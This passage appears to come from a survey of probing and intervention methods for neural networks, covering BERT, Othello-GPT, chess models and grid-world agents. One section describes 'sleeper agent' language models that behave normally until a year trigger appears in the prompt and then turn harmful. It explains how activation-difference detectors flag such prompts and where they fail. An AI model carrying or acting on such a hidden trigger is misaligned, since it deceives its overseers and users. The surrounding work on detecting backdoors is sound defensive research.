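More reliable interventions usually had more effect on BERT. It normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and most settings of AlterRep brought this close to zero. BERT then chose the form that matched the altered number, as we would expect if it uses the information. But the altered activations come from the last layer, at the position of the missing verb, and the correct verb always has the same number as the subject. The intervention may therefore have altered a choice of verb that BERT had already made, rather than a record of the subject.

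*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to later models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It reports perfect completeness for its own method, HDMI, and higher reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most of the grammatical tests. These scores depend on validation probes. An intervention that changes the probes' predictions as intended, without changing anything the network relies on, would score as complete, so papers also have to report the effect on the network's output.

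### When a flexible map makes the test too easy

Probes with enough capacity can learn a task by themselves, and interventions have a similar problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and the algorithm answers with the other person. To test whether the network implements this algorithm, the experimenter runs it on two sentences and uses an invertible map $\phi$ to convert their activations to new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The experimenter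 copies those coordinates from one sentence to the other, converts the result back to an ordinary activation, and lets the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the answer the algorithm gives when its variable is copied in the same way.

The experimenter trains $\phi$ to make the answers match. With a linear map, the method tests whether the variable has its own directions in the activations. Sutter and colleagues also tried nonlinear maps, which are themselves neural networks. On Pythia language models with random weights, these maps scored 100%. They also fit trained models that were too small to have learned the task, though not always perfectly. An untrained network has no procedure for working out who received the mango, so the map must have learned to produce activations that lead to the right name.

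They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for its task. These assumptions include that different inputs lead to different activations and that the network solves the task. Untrained networks don't meet the second assumption, so the evidence for them comes from the experiments. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data. On another task, even the nonlinear map stayed near 50% for one of the three algorithms they tested, which they attributed to insufficient capacity.

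The linear map gave a more informative result. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, it came close to a perfect score only after full training, and its score roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. An intervention is therefore better evidence when the map is simple and fails on an untrained copy of the network. Erasing or reversing a single direction uses about the simplest map possible, but testing it on an untrained copy is still useful.

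### When decodability is enough

For some applications, it does not matter whether the network uses the information. If a linear probe can recover a person's gender from a set of vectors, anyone who obtains the vectors can do the same, even if the original network never used gender. *Null It Out* introduced INLP to protect attributes like this, and Elazar and colleagues later adapted it to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds.

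A detector also needs only a dependable signal. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One such model behaves well if the prompt gives the year as 2023 but switches to harmful behaviour if it is 2024. The detector requires no examples of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues used pairs of short dialogues in which, for example, the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other,

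$$u = \mathbb{E}[\,h \mid \text{yes}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,h \mid \text{no}\,],$$

and scored each new prompt by $h^\top u$. The AUROC for separating triggered prompts from normal ones was above 99%.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that this worked because the trigger changes the activations so much that many directions separate the two groups. If so, the detector may have responded to a large change in the model's state rather than to danger in particular. It would still catch this model, but it might fail on a model whose bad behaviour developed without a planted trigger, because that model's activations might not fall into two well-separated groups.

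A high AUROC may also be less useful in practice than it sounds. Suppose 100 of a million prompts contain a trigger, and a detector catches 99 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It produces 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in a hundred is real.

A detector must also keep working on data unlike the examples used to build it. Giulianelli and colleagues' probes failed when they were moved only a few words along the same sentence. Barez and colleagues note that probes trained at one stage of a model's training become less accurate at another, so developers have to retest their detectors after updating a model. Braun's recent linear probes failed to detect benchmark questions that models were known to have trained on.

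Barez and colleagues list several appropriate uses of probes:

- establishing that information is present
- comparing how strongly different layers encode it
- auditing a model for sensitive information
- suggesting hypotheses to test with interventions
- early detection, before a closer examination

They consider it inappropriate to use probe scores as evidence that a model uses a property, as the sole basis for claiming to understand its mechanism, or as a way to judge whether it is safe. Early detection and safety judgements place different demands on a probe. An alarm gives someone a reason to examine a particular input, and a false alarm only wastes time. A judgement that a model is safe relies on the probe raising no alarm, which can also happen because the dangerous inputs differ from the examples developers used to build the probe.

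## Does a model trained on game moves represent the board?

In a board game, the moves determine the board exactly, so a short program can label every square without error. The labels in the language experiments came from annotators or automatic parsers, which make mistakes and follow one convention among several. A researcher can also train a network on lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. If a probe then recovers the board from the network's activations, either the network or the probe must have computed it from the moves. The board is a simple example of a world state, the situation that a sequence of moves, actions or sentences produces.

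### Testing a chess model through its moves

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested, without training a probe, whether a model represents the board. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 chess games. Each move was written as two squares, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5, and they could give the model the starting square and check which destination it predicted. In one example, White's bishop on f1 has five legal destinations. A prediction of g1 would probably mean that the model doesn't represent the piece as a bishop, and a prediction of g2 that it doesn't represent the piece already there.

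They also tested whether the model could locate a piece before it moved. During training, they randomly added a letter for the piece type before some moves. In the test, they gave the model a game followed by "N", for knight, and it had to predict the square of a knight that could legally move. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are for pieces that could have moved but that the player did not choose.

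| Training games | Legal destination, piece the player moved | Legal destination, another piece | Location of another piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 65.5 | 89.3 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 85.8 | 98.6 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 91.9 | 99.6 |

The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into games the model had not seen. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the lower scores for other pieces to the training data, in which players seldom make legal but pointless moves.

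With 50,000 training games, limiting the model's attention to the last 50 tokens reduced the share of its predicted destinations that were legal from 92.9% to 86.0%. A network that carried a complete board forward from move to move would not need the older moves, so this model probably recomputes at least part of the position from the game's history.

Unlike a probe's score, these tests show that the model's output depends on the board position. They don't reveal where or in what form the network stores the position, which a probe can.

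### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a representation of the board inside a network. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A disc's colour therefore depends on later moves as well as on who placed it.

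Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. It starts from random weights, so it has to learn from the games even that C4 and B4 are neighbours.

Li and colleagues trained one version on about 112,000 championship games, in which strong players were trying to win, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The synthetic games have no strategy to learn, so the best possible prediction spreads the probability over all the legal moves.

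In games it had not seen, the model's most likely next move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on synthetic games, 5.17% after training on championship games, and 93.29% without training.

To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. Even if games with the missing opening made up only a quarter of the test and contained all the errors, the error rate on them would be 0.08%. Memorised sequences cannot explain this result, but they note that the model may still have seen many of the same boards, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

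### The first probes

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the probes' error rates in per cent at five of the eight layers. Always answering "empty" is right 52.95% of the time, an error rate of about 47%.

| Network and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, linear | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
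| Championship, linear | 24.2 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Synthetic, linear | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Untrained, MLP | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Championship, MLP | 12.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Synthetic, MLP | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Linear probes on the trained networks did barely better than those on the untrained network, and their error never fell below 20.4%. The MLP probes reached an error of 1.7%. An MLP might have computed the board itself from a record of the moves, but the results on the untrained network make this unlikely. At layer 7, replacing the linear probe with an MLP reduced the error by 2.5 percentage points on the untrained network and by 20.5 points on the network trained on synthetic games.

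The MLP probes were most accurate for squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not for too long. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the network takes time to register a change and later loses some of the information.

They concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form. The evidence for this was the failure of the linear probes.

### Changing one square

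A low probe error rate does not show whether the network uses the board to choose its moves. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the colour of one disc in the activations without changing the list of moves. As Giulianelli and colleagues had done for verb agreement, they moved the activation in the direction that reduced the probe's error, in this case the MLP probe's error on the altered board. They repeated this step several times.

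Changing the board representation at a single layer was not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at layer 5, but the probe detected its original colour again at layer 6. Later layers can still use the unaltered activations of earlier moves to restore the true board. They therefore repeated the change at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. Starting too early failed because the network's representation of the board was not yet reliable, and starting too late left too few layers to use the new board.

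They scored each case by comparing the network's top $N$ moves with the $N$ moves that were legal on the altered board. Suppose four moves are legal and the network's top four include three of them. It has missed one legal move and added one illegal move, which counts as two errors. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 cases of each kind.

| Altered board | No intervention | With intervention |
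|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Errors come in pairs under this scoring, so an average of 0.12 means that at most 60 of the 1,000 cases contained any error. For the unreachable boards, the maximum is 30. These boards are the stronger test because no game in the training data could have led to them. The network therefore could not have memorised which moves go with them, yet it predicted the right ones.

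Li and colleagues also altered each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. For the synthetic version, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect of a network trained on games whose players chose moves strategically.

### "Mine" and "yours"

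Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represents the board linearly after all. They probed the same synthetic Othello-GPT and changed only the labels, calling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is.

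| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let $s = +1$ if the disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours. Let $t = +1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The colour $c$, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then the product of the two:

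| Owner $s$ | Player to move $t$ | Colour $c = st$ |
|---|---|---|
| mine (+1) | Black (+1) | black (+1) |
| yours (−1) | Black (+1) | white (−1) |
| mine (+1) | White (−1) | white (−1) |
| yours (−1) | White (−1) | black (+1) |

If the activations hold $s$ and $t$ as two separate directions, the black cases lie at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the white cases at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, like the nouns and verbs in the first section. No weighted sum of $s$ and $t$ can separate black from white, but an MLP probe can.

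The same reasoning roughly predicts the score of the failed probe. If a linear probe recognised every empty square and could only guess the colour of the others, it would be right in

$$52.95\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 47.05\% \approx 76.5\%$$

of cases. Nanda and colleagues measured 75.0%, and Li and colleagues' best linear probe had scored 79.6%. The linear probes had evidently found the empty squares and little else.

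The linear probes failed because their labels were black and white. Those categories are natural for someone looking at a board, but an Othello player needs to know which discs can be trapped, and that rule is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Their result overturns Li and colleagues' conclusion that the representation is essentially nonlinear, but it does not affect the MLP scores or the interventions.

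The new labels give the probe some help, because the experimenter has to know whose turn it is before assigning them. But the turn follows from whether the move number is odd or even, and knowing it isn't enough to determine which squares hold whose discs.

With linear directions, the interventions became much simpler. To make a square "mine", Nanda and colleagues added that square's "mine" direction, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$, to the activation at each layer:

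$$h' = h + \alpha\, w_{\text{mine}}.$$

Changing a disc's owner with a linear intervention gave an average of 0.10 errors, against 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no intervention. Removing discs by adding the "empty" direction gave 0.02 errors, against 0.11 for the gradient method. A series of gradient steps has much more room than a single fixed direction to find an unrelated change that happens to produce the desired moves. The linear interventions are therefore better evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, even though the error rates are about the same.

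### How much do the moves give away?

Nanda and colleagues' baselines are less convincing than their interventions. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game scored 61.8%. A linear probe on an untrained network scored only 34% to 37%, below the 53% from always answering "empty". That probe was probably trained or scored incorrectly, so it isn't a useful comparison. Li and colleagues' linear probes had scored 71% to 73% on an untrained network.

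A better comparison would show how much of the board one can get from the moves without working out any flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's score between two such reference points. The floor is the best score available from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score available from the whole input. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

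Garg re-examined four well-known claims, including the claim that a model represents the Othello board, by measuring how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling a probe recovers. The floor is computed from the input text alone. If the floor is 0.80 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.90 recovers half the gap. Some of the claims held up, while the input text largely explained others.

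### How the network arrives at the board

Nanda and colleagues traced some of the steps. The easiest part is determining whether a square is empty, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. The first layer's attention modules pass on information about which squares have been played, and the vectors they write point roughly opposite to the "empty" directions (an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite). After this step, a probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

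Some attention modules attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. This is consistent with the network computing the board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

The network also has a linear direction for each disc that the latest move has flipped. A probe for it reached an F1 score of 97.1. Nanda and colleagues subtracted this direction for one flipped disc and checked whether the network then predicted the moves that would be legal if the disc had not been flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the direction affects the predictions. Editing it works less well than editing the disc's owner directly. They had not expected to find the direction, because a transformer with eight layers cannot apply the flips one move at a time over a game of up to 60 moves, as a recurrent network could.

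If the network always derived its moves from the board, the full board should be readable at an earlier layer than the correct list of legal moves. But in the second half of the game, from about move 30, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the full board, and increasingly so as the game went on. The same trend appeared when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible. The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game.

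The network still used its representation of the board late in a game, when a simpler rule might often be enough because most empty squares are likely to be legal moves. Interventions after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network combines several methods for finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction in its early layers and corrects it later using the board.

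A model may represent part of the board because it helps predict moves beyond the next one. In ordinary training, the activations at move 10 help to predict move 11, but later positions also use them through attention, so training adjusts them for those later predictions as well. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello model with a "myopic" one, trained without this second influence. Probes found a much weaker representation of the board in the myopic model. That model's training was also less stable and ended with worse predictions, so the weaker representation could partly reflect a worse model overall.

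### Chess models trained on human games

The best Othello results came from models trained on random games, which can be generated in unlimited numbers. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that Nanda and colleagues' linear methods had worked poorly on the version trained on human games. Karvonen suspected the cause was the small number of human Othello games, and turned to chess, where billions of games are available online.

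He trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games. They read the games one character at a time, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", so they also had to learn that certain characters form a move. Over 99% of their moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games that a model played, every game had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn.

A linear probe classified each square as empty or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece. Karvonen also probed for the players' skill, classifying them as below 1550 or above 2050 in Elo, a rating that rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. The table gives the best accuracy across layers, in per cent.

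| Network | Square | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6 | 90.5 |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1 | 88.6 |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0 | 70.2 |

Empty squares account for much of the untrained networks' 75%. On the untrained 16-layer network, the probe's F1 score was 0.82 for empty squares but only about 0.48 for bishops. On the trained networks, it was above 0.97 for every kind of piece.

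Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in using the labels "mine" and "yours", but he trained one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the labels are equivalent to "white" and "black". $t$ is also constant within each set, which removes the difficulty with the product. His results therefore cannot show whether the chess models store colours in absolute or relative terms.

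*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used the absolute labels, black and white, for linear probes on its own chess models and reached accuracies comparable to Karvonen's. The relative encoding in Othello-GPT is thus one of several solutions. A chess piece keeps its colour for the whole game, which may make it easier for a network to store "white pawn" directly.

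To test whether the models use their representation of the board, Karvonen identified the piece a model predicted would move and deleted it from the activations by subtracting, for example, the "my pawn on C2" direction. He then sampled five new moves in each of 5,000 positions. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal for the 16-layer model.

| | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
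|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| Piece deleted from activations | 85.4 | 92.0 |

An intervention that merely stopped the model from moving that one piece could produce much of the rise from 40.5% to 92.0%. The other column helps to rule out this explanation. After the intervention, 14.6% of moves were illegal on the original board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the altered one. So at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving onto the square where the pawn had stood. Without the intervention, at most 0.1% of the moves could have been like this.

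The deletion was less precise than the edits in Othello. After Karvonen removed the pawn on C2, the probe's output for the other pawns also became less distinct.

He also computed a skill direction by taking the average activation in 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average in 2,000 games between weak ones. Subtracting this direction during play cut the 16-layer model's win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. The drop alone proves little, since most damage to a network would make it play worse. Adding the direction raised the win rate only to 72.3%.

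The gain was much larger when games began with 20 random moves. The unaltered model won 16.7% of these games, and adding the skill direction raised this to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that the model predicts how the game it has seen would continue, and random moves look like weak play, so it predicts more weak moves. His skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

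The models discussed so far were not given the board during training. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides 10 million chess games for training models to predict the complete position after every move. Researchers can use it to compare how well different designs learn to track the board, but not to determine whether a model trained only to predict moves would represent the board.

### Seven language models and a claim of 99%

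Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested whether the findings extend to other architectures. They trained GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 on Li and colleagues' games. The largest models had 7 billion parameters. Every model trained on all the synthetic games ranked an illegal move as most likely less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

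Yuan and Søgaard also criticised probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and do not show how a network arranges information as a whole. They therefore replaced probes with a method from research on word vectors in different languages. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the final-layer activations of two models on the same games, they look for a linear map

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert$$

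that turns one set into the other. In the supervised version, the experimenter tells the method which activations belong to the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version has no such pairs. It trains $W$ until a second network can no longer tell mapped activations of the first model from real activations of the second, and then refines the match. The score is the average cosine similarity after mapping.

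The abstract reports "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding", which the introduction explains as a model's ability to identify the right positions on a board without being given any link between the model and the board. But the alignment experiments in the main text map one model's activations to another's and involve no board. Their scores measure similarity between models and range from 72.6% to 97.2% without supervision, so none reaches 99%. The 99% figure should not be read as accuracy on board squares, and it is not comparable to the 99.6% of Nanda and colleagues' probe.

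The similarities are also weak evidence that the models represent the board. Every model compared was trained on only 20,000 games. The highest similarity, 97.2%, was between Bart and Mistral on synthetic games, but their most likely moves there were illegal 31.7% and 34.4% of the time. So two models can have very similar activations without either having learned the rules properly.

There are simpler reasons for two models to agree. Both read the same moves, so both could represent the number of the move and the squares already in use. Cosine similarity can also be high because of something that never varies. Take the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. Their first entries are the same and their second entries are opposite, but their cosine similarity is

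$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{101} \times \sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98.$$

If only the second entry depended on the board, the two models' representations of the board would be completely different. A comparison with untrained networks would show how much similarity arises this way. Bart and Mistral score 97.2% without supervision but 79.1% with it, which is also odd because the supervised method has more information.

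Yuan and Søgaard's move-prediction results usefully extend Li and colleagues' behavioural result to seven architectures. The alignment scores add much less, because calculating them involves neither comparing the activations with a board nor testing whether the models use one. Nanda and colleagues' interventions therefore remain better evidence that a network represents and uses the board, although Yuan and Søgaard consider their own results much stronger evidence than the earlier work.

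### Do the directions form a board?

Yuan and Søgaard were right that 64 separate probes say little about how a network arranges the squares. The linear probe for Othello has 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a label, and nothing in its design connects the "mine" direction for C4 with the one for C5. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to share parts between squares. It learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label, and uses a linear map to turn the activation into a matrix $B(h)$. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

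$$r_s^\top B(h)\, f_c.$$

This probe matched the linear probe's 99% accuracy with 52 numbers per square and 2 per label. One main direction of the learned label vectors separated empty from occupied squares, and another separated "mine" from "yours". A three-dimensional plot of the learned square vectors showed the board's rows and columns.

Lee and colleagues point out that their probe has only 57.5% as many parameters as the linear one (56,582 against 98,304). But a third of the linear probe's parameters are redundant, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Compared with the remaining 65,536, the new probe saves about 14%. The squares share some structure, but they still need 52 dimensions, when 64 would be enough to give each square its own.

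Their interventions produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. However, they tried different strengths for each test case and searched for the best combination. In Karvonen's experiments, searching for a suitable strength for each move raised the share of his altered model's moves that were legal to about 98%, from 92% with one fixed strength. The near-zero errors therefore show that a suitable change exists in these directions, but overstate how reliably one could make it without knowing the answer.

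Models that learn more than one version of the game also represent the board linearly. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains transformers on several variants of Othello, either separately or mixed together. Some variants change the rules, and one scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every variant, although they were less accurate in models trained on a mixture. A mixed model has to apply different rules to the same moves, so the result read by a probe trained on one variant's boards depends on which game is being played.

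## Do models of actions and instructions represent the state of their surroundings?

Every Othello game begins with the same four discs, so the moves alone determine the board. Most instructions and actions have no fixed starting point. The result of "Pour the first beaker into the second" depends on what the beakers contain, so the model usually also receives a description of the starting situation. A probe can then score well by recovering that description from the input. These experiments therefore need a baseline that repeats the starting situation, in addition to the untrained network.

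### Beakers and chests in short texts

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, included such a baseline. They took BART and T5, two encoder-decoder transformers already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and trained them further on two kinds of short text. Alchemy texts list the amount and colour of liquid in each beaker, followed by instructions to pour, drain or mix. TextWorld texts are transcripts of a simple adventure game in which a player opens chests and picks up keys.

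The probe decides which statements about the final situation are true, such as "the second beaker has 2 green". The frozen encoder turns each statement $\phi$ into a vector $e_\phi$. For an Alchemy text, the probe averages the vectors of the words that first described beaker $b$ into $\bar{h}_b$, and chooses the statement with the highest score:

$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\max_{\phi}\; e_\phi^\top W\, \bar{h}_b.$$

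The encoder reads in both directions, so its vectors for the opening description can reflect a later instruction to drain the beaker. In TextWorld, a statement can also be "unknown", for example if the player hasn't looked inside a chest yet.

The table gives the percentage of beakers or objects for which every statement was right, and the percentage of texts for which the whole situation was right.

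| What the probe reads | One beaker | All beakers | One object | Whole game state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common final state) | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |
| Nothing (starting state repeated) | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |

Many beakers still hold their original contents at the end, so repeating the starting state gets 62.7% of them right. The probe on T5 scores 13 points higher. It also gets every beaker right for one text in seven, which repeating the starting state never does. T5's activations therefore reflect some of the effects of the instructions, but far from all. Most of this ability came from training on ordinary text, since T5 still scored 74.1% on single beakers without the extra training on Alchemy.

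Li, Nye and Andreas then trained probes on individual words to find where the models encoded state information. In Alchemy, probes predicted a beaker's final contents best from the words describing that beaker, especially the colour word. Probes on words describing a different beaker did barely better than always guessing the most common final state. In TextWorld the information was spread more widely. Predicting an object's state from mentions of a different object lowered the score by only 1.4 points with T5 and 2.4 with BART.

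They used this result to edit the state. They took two texts with the same starting list, one ending with an instruction to empty beaker 1 and the other with an instruction to empty beaker 2. In the encoder's output for the first text, they replaced the vectors for beaker 2's description with the corresponding vectors from the second text. If the vectors encode each beaker's contents, the combined vectors represent both beakers as empty, and the decoder should no longer generate instructions to pour from either. With the combined vectors, 75.4% of T5's next instructions made sense for two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. BART's figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

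The decoder evidently uses the information the encoder stores at those words. But the edit moved whole vectors without using the probe's weights, so it doesn't show that the decoder uses the same directions as the probe. Li, Nye and Andreas add that they cannot tell whether the models make mistakes in their text because they represent the situation incorrectly.

### A blindfolded agent in a grid world

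Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, studied an agent's actions rather than texts. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey key". Each cell of the grid has an object type and a colour. The simpler of their two levels is a single room of 6 × 6 cells containing the agent and eight objects, arranged differently each time.

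They trained six-layer transformers to predict the next action in a million successful runs by a scripted agent. One model received the current layout at every step. The "blindfolded" model received only the instruction, the first layout and the actions so far. Learning from these inputs alone proved too hard, so for half of the training time they also showed it the last layout before the agent reached its goal. In tests, the only layout it received was the first.

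For each action, a two-layer MLP probe read the activation at one layer and reconstructed the layout that resulted from the action. Yun and colleagues scored the agent's location by accuracy. For object types and colours they used mean average precision (mAP), because most cells are empty and a probe could reach high accuracy by calling every cell empty. To calculate it for one type, such as keys, one ranks all the cells by the probability that the probe gives to "key". If $n_c$ cells really contain type $c$, and the $k$-th of these appears at rank $r_k$, then

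$$\mathrm{AP}_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{k=1}^{n_c} \frac{k}{r_k}, \qquad \mathrm{mAP} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathrm{AP}_c,$$

where $C$ is the number of types. If there are two keys and the probe ranks them first and fourth, the average precision for keys is $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. Keys count as much as empty cells in the final average.

The table shows the best result across layers for the one-room level, in per cent. "Nearby" means the 3 × 3 block of cells around the agent.

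| What the probe reads | Agent's location | Nearby types | Nearby colours | All types | All colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first layout repeated) | 7.4 | 39.8 | 23.2 | 82.2 | 80.1 |
| Blindfolded model, untrained | 10.2 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 24.4 | 19.7 |
| Blindfolded model | 99.5 | 75.2 | 75.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Blindfolded model, trained without instructions | 88.1 | 62.0 | 40.9 | 44.3 | 21.4 |
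| Model that receives every layout | 97.8 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 56.6 | 48.5 |

The location result is the strongest. The blindfolded model does not receive the agent's location after the first step, and the only way to work it out is to add up the agent's turns and moves. The scores for nearby cells are also well above both baselines, and getting these cells right requires combining the location with the first layout.

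Across the whole grid, however, the trained model does worse than a simple baseline. Its probe beats the untrained model's by 40 points on object types, but falls 18 points short of repeating the first layout, which the model receives as input. Few objects move during a run, so a model that tracked everything would keep the first layout and change a few cells. Beating an untrained network is therefore not evidence that a model fully tracks its surroundings.

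This comparison puts the transformer at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a separate module compresses each layout into a single vector before the transformer receives it. When Yun and colleagues probed that vector for the exact layout it had just encoded, the score for all types was only 73.0. So even before any tracking begins, some of the detail is either lost or stored in a form this probe can't recover.

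The model that received every layout did better than the blindfolded one on nearby cells but worse on the grid as a whole. Yun and colleagues suggest that its activations can mainly encode what matters for the next move, because the input always includes the current layout.

Training without instructions lowered every score, and the colour score fell most. Over the whole grid, it dropped from 67.4 to 21.4, about the same as for the untrained model. This is probably because colours don't affect the next action unless there is an instruction such as to find the grey key. Yun and colleagues instead argue that colours and types occur only in the instructions, which cannot be the reason here because the layouts they gave the model specify the colour of every object. Their explanation better fits a further test in which models received no layouts. In that test, instructions raised the score for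 nearby types from 55.8 to 61.3, but the score for whether a nearby cell was occupied rose only from 87.1 to 88.1.

The harder level has four rooms with lockable doors and multi-step tasks, such as opening a door and then putting a key next to a ball. The probe on the blindfolded model still located the agent 99.0% of the time. It scored 74.7 on nearby types, compared with 49.9 for an untrained model and 34.9 for repeating the first layout. It did much worse on colours, scoring 47.1 on nearby ones, only 12 points above the untrained model. Its colour score for the whole grid was 41.1, compared with 85.1 for repeating the first layout.

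In the one-room level, the blindfolded model performed competitively with the model that received every layout. The 108 test tasks included colour-object combinations that Yun and colleagues had kept out of the training runs. In the four-room level, the blindfolded model succeeded less often than the other model, though both did far better than random actions. Yun and colleagues take this as further evidence that internal representations of the layout matter for choosing actions. But they did not intervene on those representations, so the model might choose its actions in some other way. Nobody has tested whether it would turn elsewhere if the key's position were changed in its activations.

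### Programs whose commands change meaning

As with the Othello probes, the MLP probe for BabyAI might compute the agent's location itself from a record of the actions. The untrained baseline doesn't rule this out, because training could make that record easier to decode without making the network track the agent's location.

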